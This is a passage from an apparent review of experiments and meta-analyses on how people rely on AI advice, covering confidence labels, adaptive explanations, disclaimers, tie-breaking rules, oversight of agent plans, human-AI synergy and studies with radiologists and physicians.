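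Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and second answers where the label pointed the right way, and by 2 points where it pointed the wrong way. Fregosi and colleagues call these cases "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", which is an unusual use of the words. Even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong about one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, so a single confident mistake does not make it miscalibrated. Their result is better read as a measure of how far people follow the label. People followed it even though it was barely better than chance across the 15 cases with a high or low label.

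The misleading labels did harm whether the AI was right or wrong. More people abandoned right answers when the AI gave a wrong one with high confidence. Among people who were wrong at first, most rejected the AI's right answer when it came with low confidence, but most accepted it when it came with high confidence. However, every participant saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

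Other studies differ on how much confidence scores matter. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people relied on the AI more appropriately when they could see its confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, confidence was a poor predictor of whether people switched to the AI's answer, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which confidence scores made people's trust better calibrated but weren't enough to improve joint decisions. The radiologist's example suggests one reason. Even a perfect score helps her only if it sometimes falls below her own chance of being right, because otherwise she has no reason to overrule the software.

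The same paper mentions research in which people made better decisions with an AI that overstated its confidence. Exaggeration probably works the way explanations often do, by making people follow more advice, both good and bad, and it depends on misleading them.

### Adapting the advice to the user's trust

The same display is unlikely to suit both people who trust an AI too little and people who trust it too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore changed the display according to how much each person trusted the AI at that moment. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed simulated patients. Each participant worked through 30 problems in a row using the two-step procedure, with the AI's confidence shown beside its answer. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

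Trust strongly affected the doctors' next decision. When the AI disagreed with a doctor's first diagnosis and was wrong, doctors with high trust accepted its diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% at lower levels of trust. When the AI disagreed and was right, doctors with low trust rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 40% at higher levels of trust.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried two remedies. When trust was below 5, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation that gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. They measured inappropriate reliance by adding the share of wrong advice that people accepted to the share of right advice that they rejected. When trust was low, supporting explanations cut this total by 9 to 38%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. When trust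 was high, counter-explanations cut it by 19 to 36%. Because the total fell in both cases, any increase in one kind of error was smaller than the decrease in the other.

Giving everyone the same explanation all the time worked less well. Always showing explanations that supported the AI's answer made the doctors less accurate. This fits the earlier experiments, in which explanations made people accept wrong advice. Supporting explanations may help only people who would otherwise dismiss the AI's answer.

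The explanations may not deserve all the credit. People who received a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and a wait can help by itself. In a separate test, a ten-second pause at moments of high trust reduced inappropriate reliance without any new information. A ten-second message at moments of low trust, claiming that the AI was thinking, did not help. (It wasn't thinking.)

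The remedies also worked when a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, replaced the simulated AI. At moments of very low or very high trust, accuracy after a disagreement was 67.8% with the adapted explanations and 58.4% without them. But the main comparisons cover only these moments, and the explanations people had already seen could affect who reached them, so the groups are less comparable than randomly assigned groups normally are. Each group also had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

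This method would be harder to use outside an experiment. Participants rated their trust after every problem and always found out who had been right. Most doctors wouldn't put up with such frequent ratings or find out quickly who was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of right and wrong answers, but their best estimate had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust people reported. High trust is also sometimes justified. If the AI is much more accurate than its user, a system that raises doubts whenever trust exceeds 8 will sometimes lead the user to reject good advice.

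### Warnings, highlighted doubts and unstated answers

Many chatbots display a standing reminder to check their answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared such a disclaimer with two more elaborate designs. The researchers randomly assigned 400 people to four groups. Participants in every group answered two questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After a first attempt, they saw advice written by GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be good about as often as bad.

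One group saw the plain advice, and another saw it with a sentence asking them to verify the information. The third group saw the advice with red and pink highlighting on words where the model's confidence was low. The fourth group got an implicit answer, which gave reasons for an option without naming it or set out a calculation without the last step. The table gives the results for the law school questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

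| Advice shown | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 38% |
| With an implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

People accepted less wrong advice with all three designs. With either highlighting or implicit answers, they also accepted less of the right advice, although those declines could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

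A fixed sentence that is identical on good and bad advice is unlikely to be the best way to help people tell them apart, because it can at most prompt them to look harder. The evidence for it is also thin. Bo and colleagues tested this ratio 12 times, testing each of the three designs once on the law school questions and three times on the jar estimates, with a different scoring method each time. Only one result was significant (p = .04), which could easily happen if none of the designs worked. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes.

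The highlighting marked words to which the model had given a probability below about 61%, with a stronger red below about 37%. Its weakness was different: a reader who takes the red words for doubtful facts may check the wrong part of the answer, because a model can split probability between two correct phrasings and can give high probability to the words of a false statement. People in this group rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did, and their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

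Implicit answers took the most time to use. In the jar task, people who had to finish the calculation themselves spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who saw the number. Many seem to have decided that the calculation was not worth the effort. When the advice would have improved their estimates, 67% of people given implicit answers moved towards it at all, compared with 91% of those who saw the number. When the advice would not have helped, the figures were 57% and 85%.

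### Combining judgements by rule

In all of these designs, one person still has to work out whether the AI's advice is good. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that removes this task, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who doesn't see the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

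The 100 mammograms that Ana and Ben read show how this works. Ana read 70 correctly and the AI 80. They agreed on 62, of which 56 were right, and those 62 answers are final. The other 38 go to a second radiologist. If she is also right 70% of the time, whether Ana or the AI made the mistake, she will read about 27 of them correctly. That brings the total to about 83, more than the 80 the AI would get alone, and nobody has to judge the AI's advice.

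The sum assumes that cases that misled the AI are no harder than usual for the second radiologist. Berger and colleagues found otherwise when they applied the procedure to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and criminal rearrest. In disagreements, the tiebreaker was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% when the AI was wrong. With those rates, the mammogram total drops to about 80, no better than the AI alone.

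People who received advice in the usual way did worse still, because they rarely changed their minds. They adopted correct advice that contradicted them in only 34% of cases, though they rejected wrong advice in 80%. On the 100 mammograms, this behaviour would produce a score of about 75. The procedure beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It also did better than 11 of 16 displays that included explanations or similar help, about as well as two, and worse than three. All three came from Lai and Tan's hotel-review study, in which people were too inaccurate to be useful tiebreakers.

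The gain depends on the AI usually being right. The procedure was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time across the ten sets, which favours the procedure. Someone mainly worried about the AI's mistakes would choose advice instead.

The procedure also requires a second person in 22 to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues compared it with a single person receiving advice, so some of the improvement may come from having two people rather than from keeping their judgements independent. A fairer test would also give the advised person a colleague to consult. In addition, nobody worked under the procedure. The researchers assembled its results from decisions that people had made alone. A real tiebreaker would know that every case she sees is disputed, and might decide differently.

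Taking the final decision away from the first person has drawbacks. Suppose a radiologist knows that a suspicious shadow is a scar from an old operation. With ordinary advice she could overrule the software, but under the rule she has only one vote, and a second radiologist who hasn't heard about the operation may side with the software. Responsibility is also less clear, because at least one person has always chosen the final answer, but that may not be the person who examined the patient. And when the first person and the AI make the same mistake, as they did in six of the 100 mammograms and in some of the face pairs, no one looks again.

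However, people who always judge cases unaided keep practising, so they should be less likely to lose their skills as Bainbridge's operators did.

### Checking an agent's plan and its actions

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching for flights and then booking one. The person overseeing it can check its plan and then its actions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) separated these two stages. In the study, 248 participants supervised an agent through six simulated tasks, including a currency exchange, a credit card payment and a trip to Japan. Some could edit the agent's written plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some neither.

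The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which current models far surpass, so its failure rates are out of date. The split of its errors between the two stages is more informative. In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step and the agent could take only one action per step, so the second transaction never happened. Participants could not add a step later, so if they didn't change the plan, the task always failed, however closely they checked the individual actions. Editing the plan raised the success rate only to between 10% and 13%, because most people didn't notice the problem.

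The plan for the trip to Japan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could only edit the plan could not see this, and 3% of them got a correct result, compared with 22 to 23% of people who checked the actions. The agent failed on 235 of the 717 occasions when it had a high-quality plan, nearly always because it filled in a detail wrongly or could not produce a valid action.

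Human involvement could also make the agent less successful. Its original plan for setting an alarm was perfect, and with no human involvement the agent succeeded 95% of the time. When people could edit the plan but not the actions, success fell to 75%. Averaged over all six tasks, involvement at both stages barely raised success, from 54% with no involvement to 56%, and people reported a higher mental workload. Involvement at either stage made people less confident about that stage.

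Taking part also did not make people better at knowing when to trust the agent. Three of the tasks began with flawed plans. Among people who could not edit these plans, only 3 to 21% said they distrusted them, depending on the task. The flawed plans looked like good ones because they were orderly and covered most of what the user had asked for.

A person can compare an agent's plan with her request, item by item, to see whether anything is missing, but she can't tell from the plan whether the agent will later enter the right amount or account number. Those details appear only when the agent is about to act, so that is the time to check them, especially if the action is hard to undo. He and colleagues suggest two changes, which they didn't test. The first is to show the action that the agent expects to take beside each step of the plan, so that people can see what an edit would change. The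 second is to let the agent run through the whole task in a simulation, so that a person can inspect the outcome and correct the plan before any money moves.

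## What the pooled results of many experiments show

Experiments on AI advice often disagree, partly because they use different tasks and systems and have few participants. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Since one experiment may measure accuracy and another speed, researchers first convert each result into a standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far individual scores lie from the average. If radiologists score 70% alone and 75% with software, and the standard deviation is 10 points, the standardised difference is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. But if the standard deviation is only 4 points, a "medium" difference of 0.5 is just 2 points.

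A meta-analysis also reports heterogeneity, usually as I², the percentage of variation between results beyond sampling error. A figure above 90% means that the experiments differ for reasons other than chance, so the average may describe few of them well. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine early articles. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone by 0.59 on average, with an I² of 85%. The true effect in another such study would probably fall between -0.54 and 1.71, so although AI advice clearly helped on average, it could still do harm in a new setting.

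### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that had scored people alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), a gain called augmentation. They did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with a difference of -0.23 (95% interval -0.39 to -0.07). This shortfall is called negative synergy. The two together still did much better than the weaker one alone, so the typical result lies between the two.

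Synergy was not always negative, either. It varied widely between experiments (I² = 97.7%) and was positive in 140 of the 315 results from decision tasks scored by accuracy. Some of those 140 are probably due to chance, but Vaccaro and colleagues also found that synergy was strongly related to whether the human or the AI did better alone.

| More accurate alone | Effects | Augmentation | Synergy |
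|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | 0.73 | -0.53 |
| Person | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

(When the person is better alone, augmentation and synergy are the same comparison, which is why the two figures in the bottom row match.)

One study in the collection shows the pattern using the same design for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. People judging hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow its advice every time. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, well above what they or the AI scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but other differences between the tasks might also explain the results.

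The average mostly reflects one arrangement, because in more than 95% of the systems the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, the AI classified the images on which it was predicted to be more confident than a person, and people classified the rest. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Synergy was also positive on average (0.19) in tasks where people created something, such as a text, but this estimate is based on 34 effects and could be due to chance.

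The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone. This pattern can appear when researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues did not find it in the results for synergy.

### A second analysis, run by AI agents

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. As of October 26, 2026, it covered 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Augmentation was 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61) and synergy was -0.35 (interval -0.52 to -0.18).

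The synergy figure is based on much less data. Most of the researchers never tested the AI alone, so only 171 effects from 54 experiments allow the comparison. Those experiments may be unusual, and the two averages come largely from different studies. Synergy was -0.20 without eight outlying experiments and -0.23 in the 2024 analysis, so there is no good evidence that it has become worse since then.

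AI agents did nearly all the work. One agent started with papers found through database searches and earlier reviews, followed citations in both directions, and collected 15,495 records. Another read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. A third looked for the full text of each, decided whether the paper qualified, and copied out the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants. The process repeats on a schedule, so the published figures will change as new papers appear.

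The checks on this work were limited. The researchers reviewed 30 papers themselves at each of the three stages, which they call a sanity check. An agent built on a different company's model also checked 30 random papers per stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. The disagreements on full papers arose because the agent could not open the text. It found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked.

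Even if a sample of 30 papers contains no errors, nearly one in ten of all the papers could still have them. Missed studies are even harder to detect. The screening agent rejected about 13,100 records. If it was wrong about 1% of them, it missed about 130 papers, which is a lot compared with the 420 it included, yet a sample of 30 rejected records would usually contain none of them. The best reassurance is that the results resemble those of 2024, when people extracted the data by hand.

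### Why useful advice can go with negative synergy

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out the conditions for synergy and applies them to seven medical datasets. In one dataset, medical professionals classified heart recordings, saw a simulated AI's answer and then decided again. They were right 59% of the time alone and 66% of the time after seeing the AI's answer, while the AI alone was right 70% of the time.

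The 840 decisions show where both the gain and the shortfall came from. The professionals switched to the AI's answer 71 times when it was right and 12 times when it was wrong, so taking advice helped them a good deal. They also kept their own answer against the AI's 173 times, and were right in 71 of those cases and wrong in 102. Each time they wrongly overruled the AI, they lost a point that the AI alone would have scored. (In one further case, they found the right answer after both had been wrong.)

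As in Ana's case, a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone only if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling it. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants overruled correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they did worse than the AI alone.

A stronger AI makes this condition harder to meet, even if people judge its advice just as well. Suppose a radiologist working alone is right about 70% of difficult mammograms. With software, she overrules 60% of its wrong advice and 10% of its right advice. If the software is right about 75 images in 100, she corrects 15 of its mistakes and spoils 7.5 right answers, for a total of 82.5. If better software is right about 95, she corrects 3 mistakes and spoils 9.5 right answers, for a total of 88.5. The better software raises her score by 18.5 points instead of 12.5. But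 synergy falls from plus 7.5 points to minus 6.5, because the better software gives her fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. To avoid negative synergy, she could overrule no more than about 3% of its right advice.

We should therefore expect negative synergy when the AI is much stronger than the person, unless the person almost never overrules it without good reason. Campagner and colleagues found the same split as the 2024 meta-analysis. Of their seven datasets, synergy appeared only in the three where people were more accurate than the AI, and not in the four where the AI was more accurate.

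They call this failure a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But they also report that, in all four datasets without synergy, people kept their own answer in at least two thirds of their disagreements with the AI. When people did so, they were wrong more often than right.

Synergy also depends on whether the person and the AI make different mistakes. If both misread the same mammogram, neither can correct the other. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a mathematical analysis, the more accurate the person and the AI are, the less their errors can overlap if the team is to outperform either one alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a limited range in which an AI is good enough to help but not so good that it would do better alone. The range narrows as the person and the AI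 rely more on the same information, because people then count the shared evidence twice.

Some overlap between a person's errors and an algorithm's is tolerable. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) gives an example in which both do worse on the same kind of case but still perform better together than either does alone. However, the pattern of errors that makes a combination better does not seem to arise by itself. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), current models lacked it on a range of forecasting questions, and prompting them to make different errors from people helped little.

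Whether negative synergy matters depends on the alternative. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the hospital can choose only between a doctor with software and a doctor without it, so the figure it needs is augmentation. Average accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. A radiologist who lowers it slightly by overruling good advice may still be worth having if she catches a few disastrous errors. But if the AI could do the job alone and the experiment measured everything that counts, negative synergy means the person's involvement makes the results worse.

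### What explanations add

Comparing people who have AI advice and explanations with people working alone cannot show whether the explanations help, because it mixes their effect with that of the advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) separated the two effects by pooling 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people without any support by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had only the advice by just 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16). If individual accuracy typically varies by 10 points, a difference of 0.09 is less than one point.

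Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated how much flaws in each study could have distorted its results, such as not reporting how people were assigned to groups or excluding participants afterwards. The added benefit of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it could easily be due to chance. Only four studies had a high risk, but without them the overall benefit fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

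The type of explanation made no significant difference. The added benefit was 0.11 for explanations that showed which features had influenced the AI, 0.07 for similar cases and -0.02 for counterfactuals.

*AutoAnalysis* found significantly larger augmentation in experiments where the AI explained its output (p = .002). This seems to contradict Haag, but the two analyses compare different things.

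| Analysis | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | person with AI against person alone | 0.53 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | that gain in experiments with explanations against the gain in other experiments | larger with explanations |
| Haag | person with AI and explanations against person alone | 0.52 |
| Haag | person with AI and explanations against person with AI only | 0.09 |

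Suppose that in one experiment people score 60% alone and 75% with an AI that explains its advice. In another, people score 70% alone and 75% with an AI that gives no explanation. The gain is 15 points with explanations and 5 without. But if the first experiment had included a group that saw the same advice without explanations, that group might have scored 74%. The explanations would then have added one point, and the rest of the difference would arise because people in the first experiment had more to gain from the advice. Both published findings can therefore be true.

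Haag's comparison is the better guide to what explanations do, because both groups received AI advice and only one also saw an explanation. The link in *AutoAnalysis* could reflect differences in the tasks, the people or the strength of the AI. It is also one of many links that Vaccaro and colleagues tested without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat such links as ideas for future experiments. In their 2024 analysis, which found no such link, augmentation was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without.

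Haag's result covers only highlighted features, similar cases and counterfactuals, whereas a language model's explanation is usually a written argument. Such arguments helped students considerably in Cohen and colleagues' small experiment with law school questions, but nobody has yet pooled enough experiments of that kind to say whether this is typical.

### Explanations with outcome feedback

An average effect close to zero can hide a benefit that appears only under certain conditions. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think one such condition is outcome feedback, which means telling people the right answer after each case. People who see an explanation and then the outcome can learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes, rather than judging them only by how convincing they sound.

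The researchers went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments had not given people a chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Only ten of the papers included groups that received outcome feedback.

Synergy was positive (0.30) when explanations came with feedback, but the interval of -0.18 to 0.48 included zero. Synergy was negative (-0.31, interval -0.48 to -0.11) when explanations came without feedback. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

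These results are correlational, because none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Studies with feedback may have had more synergy for other reasons. The figure of 0.30 is based on 24 effects, and only four of the papers showed people both explanations and outcomes. The largest contributor was Bansal and colleagues' experiment, in which the people and the AI were evenly matched. Even matching makes synergy easier to achieve with or without feedback. Explanations added nothing significant in that experiment, even though people received feedback.

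Berger and colleagues reran their analysis, adding the characteristics from the 2024 meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. But with so few papers, these adjustments cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effects of everything else that was different about those studies.

A proper test would randomly assign people to four groups, with explanations, feedback, both or neither. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should help more when people also get feedback. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments close to this design, with 1,511 people in total. Participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Some saw which factors had influenced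 the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple, and some learned the outcome after each case.

Explanations did not measurably improve accuracy, with or without feedback. Feedback alone reduced people's errors significantly in the first experiment but not in the second. It also made people more likely to go beyond the AI's estimate (21% of cases, compared with 8% without feedback) and to move away from it (7%, compared with 3%).

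This is weak evidence against the idea. Only ten cases counted towards the results, and since the AI was right about 79% of the time, a participant would typically have seen it make about two mistakes, which is very little to learn from. The AI was also better than people at the task, so synergy would have been hard to achieve. A stronger test would use a task that people and the AI do about equally well, give each participant at least a hundred cases, and compare the four groups on the last cases, after people have had time to learn. It would also need to score people and the AI separately on those cases, because Ahn and colleagues measured whether predictions improved, not whether they beat the better of the two.

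## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Crowd workers who judge hotel reviews have little knowledge to check an AI's advice against, and little to lose if it is wrong. Doctors have relevant knowledge and more at stake, so results from lay people may not apply to them. Yet 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants. Seven of the 22 only simulated an AI, and about 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. In a wider review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers largely overlook the need to reproduce realistic decisions.

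It isn't obvious whether experts would follow wrong AI advice more or less often than laypeople. A radiologist can see that a software mark is wrong where a layperson could only guess, but she may also be busy and used to software that is nearly always right.

### When experts receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which established the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by level of experience.

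| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists did almost as well as the most experienced. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right. A hospital that checked its junior staff's results while the software was working well would not find out how much worse they do when it is wrong.

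The table compares right advice with wrong advice, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without advice. Part of the drop may come from losing the benefit of right advice rather than from being misled by wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a comparison without AI. Wrong AI advice made their decisions significantly less accurate than having no AI. Right advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable, which must refer to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot grow tenfold. For someone who is right half the time, a tenfold increase in the odds means being right about 91% of the time.

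Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, also measured accuracy without AI, and tested whether explanations protect clinicians from biased AI advice. They gave 457 clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some of the AI predictions came from a normal model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, tend to diagnose pneumonia in patients over a certain age. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps explaining the predictions. For the biased model, these highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so a careful reader could in principle have noticed that something was wrong.

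Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About two thirds of the clinicians did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased. Clinicians who don't know this have little reason to treat a bright patch in the wrong part of a heat map as a warning, and may assume the AI has detected something they can't see.

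### Language models with deliberate errors

A language model writes several sentences of reasoning that a doctor can at least compare with the patient's notes, whereas a mark on a mammogram gives her little to check. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested whether doctors with training in AI would catch the mistakes of a language model they were free to ignore. The trial took place in Pakistan, and all 44 participants had completed a structured course on using ChatGPT or a similar model, according to the trial's registration, Veeva's *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

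Each doctor worked through six written cases. Half of the doctors could consult error-free advice, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 7.3 to 20.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by roughly 28 points. The errors lowered these doctors' scores despite their training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped. It also shares the mammography study's weakness of having no group without AI.

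Another experiment, in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), let physicians answer before they saw the model's output. After a biased response from the model, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. Their third answers, given after they had also seen the model's reasoning, were no better. The measure groups doctors who followed bad advice with doctors who sensibly ignored it and kept their original answer, so the result may not reflect overreliance. The physicians were much more likely to rate biased responses as neutral or poor, so some of them had probably noticed the problem. The size of the effect is also very uncertain, with an odds ratio of 46 and an interval from 6 to nearly 5,900.

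A follow-up to the Pakistani trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, will test whether it helps to tell doctors how accurate the model usually is and show them a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. In March 2026 the university was still recruiting the 50 participants. Earlier experiments with confidence scores suggest that the signal will help only if it tends to be low when the advice is wrong.

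### Why radiologists gain less than they could

These studies planted wrong advice, so they could mainly detect overreliance and don't show whether doctors rely on AI too much in general. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave 180 radiologists the real predictions of a chest X-ray model and found that, overall, the radiologists used the predictions too little.

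The radiologists read X-rays with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They estimated the probability of each condition, so the researchers could measure how far the AI shifted their beliefs. The history made their assessments more accurate, but on average the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Its predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was present or absent, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

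Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who correctly combines the AI's information with the radiologists' own, and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same image.

An invented example shows how the two errors can cancel out. Suppose half the images in a group show disease. A radiologist reads one image and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, while the AI puts them at 9 to 1. If the two had independent evidence, she should multiply the odds and get 27 to 1, or about 96%. But if the AI has already taken account of everything she noticed, her reading adds nothing, and the right answer is the AI's 9 to 1, or 90%. If she then treats the two as independent but also gives the AI too little weight,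 counting its 9 to 1 as only 3 to 1, she multiplies 3 by 3 and still gets the right answer of 9 to 1.

When she and the AI disagree, the two errors add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose her reading is 3 to 1 against disease and the AI's is still 9 to 1 in favour. The right probability of disease is still 90%. Treating the two readings as independent lowers it to 75%, or 3 to 1 in favour, and underweighting the AI as well lowers it to even odds. Both errors pull her towards her own opinion in the cases where the AI's advice could have changed her decision.

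This helps reconcile the study with the one on mammograms, because a radiologist can give an AI too little weight on average and still be misled when it is wrong. The settings also differed. Dratsch and colleagues first showed their participants ten correct suggestions in a row, and gave them a definite category instead of a probability.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to correct these errors, a hospital would usually do better to send each case either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. This conclusion is based on how these radiologists used this particular model, and a hospital would first need a reliable way to decide how to assign each case.

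Doctors have also left useful advice from language models unused. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model, in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. However, the physicians wrote their own prompts, while the researchers wrote the prompts when they tested the model alone. Some physicians may therefore have received worse advice than the model could give, rather than rejecting good advice.

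### When explanations help experts

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence in favour of explanations. It reports two experiments in which experts did tasks close to their daily work. In the first, the workers of one shift at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects such as missing components. In the second, 113 American radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. All participants saw a score from the AI between 0 and 100, and half also saw a heat map.

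The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on images showing a defect or disease and accuracy on images showing neither. Always giving the more common answer therefore doesn't produce a high score.

| Participants | Balanced accuracy | Followed right predictions | Followed wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 88.6% | 93.5% | 13.6% |
| Factory workers, score and heat map | 96.3% | 98.6% | 3.1% |
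| Radiologists, score only | 79.1% | 72.4% | 42.3% |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 83.8% | 82.1% | 49.2% |

Heat maps improved accuracy significantly in both experiments. Factory workers followed more right predictions and fewer wrong ones, as supporters of explanations had hoped. Radiologists followed more of both, much like Bansal and colleagues' crowd workers, and became more accurate because most predictions were right. The gap between how often participants followed right and wrong predictions grew from about 30 points to 33 among radiologists, and from 80 to more than 95 among factory workers.

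The extra wrong predictions did not make the radiologists miss more disease on average. They identified 90.4% of the diseased images with or without heat maps, compared with 71.4% for the AI. With heat maps they raised fewer false alarms. Both groups with heat maps also scored slightly above the AI alone, which reached 95.6% on the factory images and 82.2% on the X-rays. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiments cannot show whether people with AI also did better than people alone.

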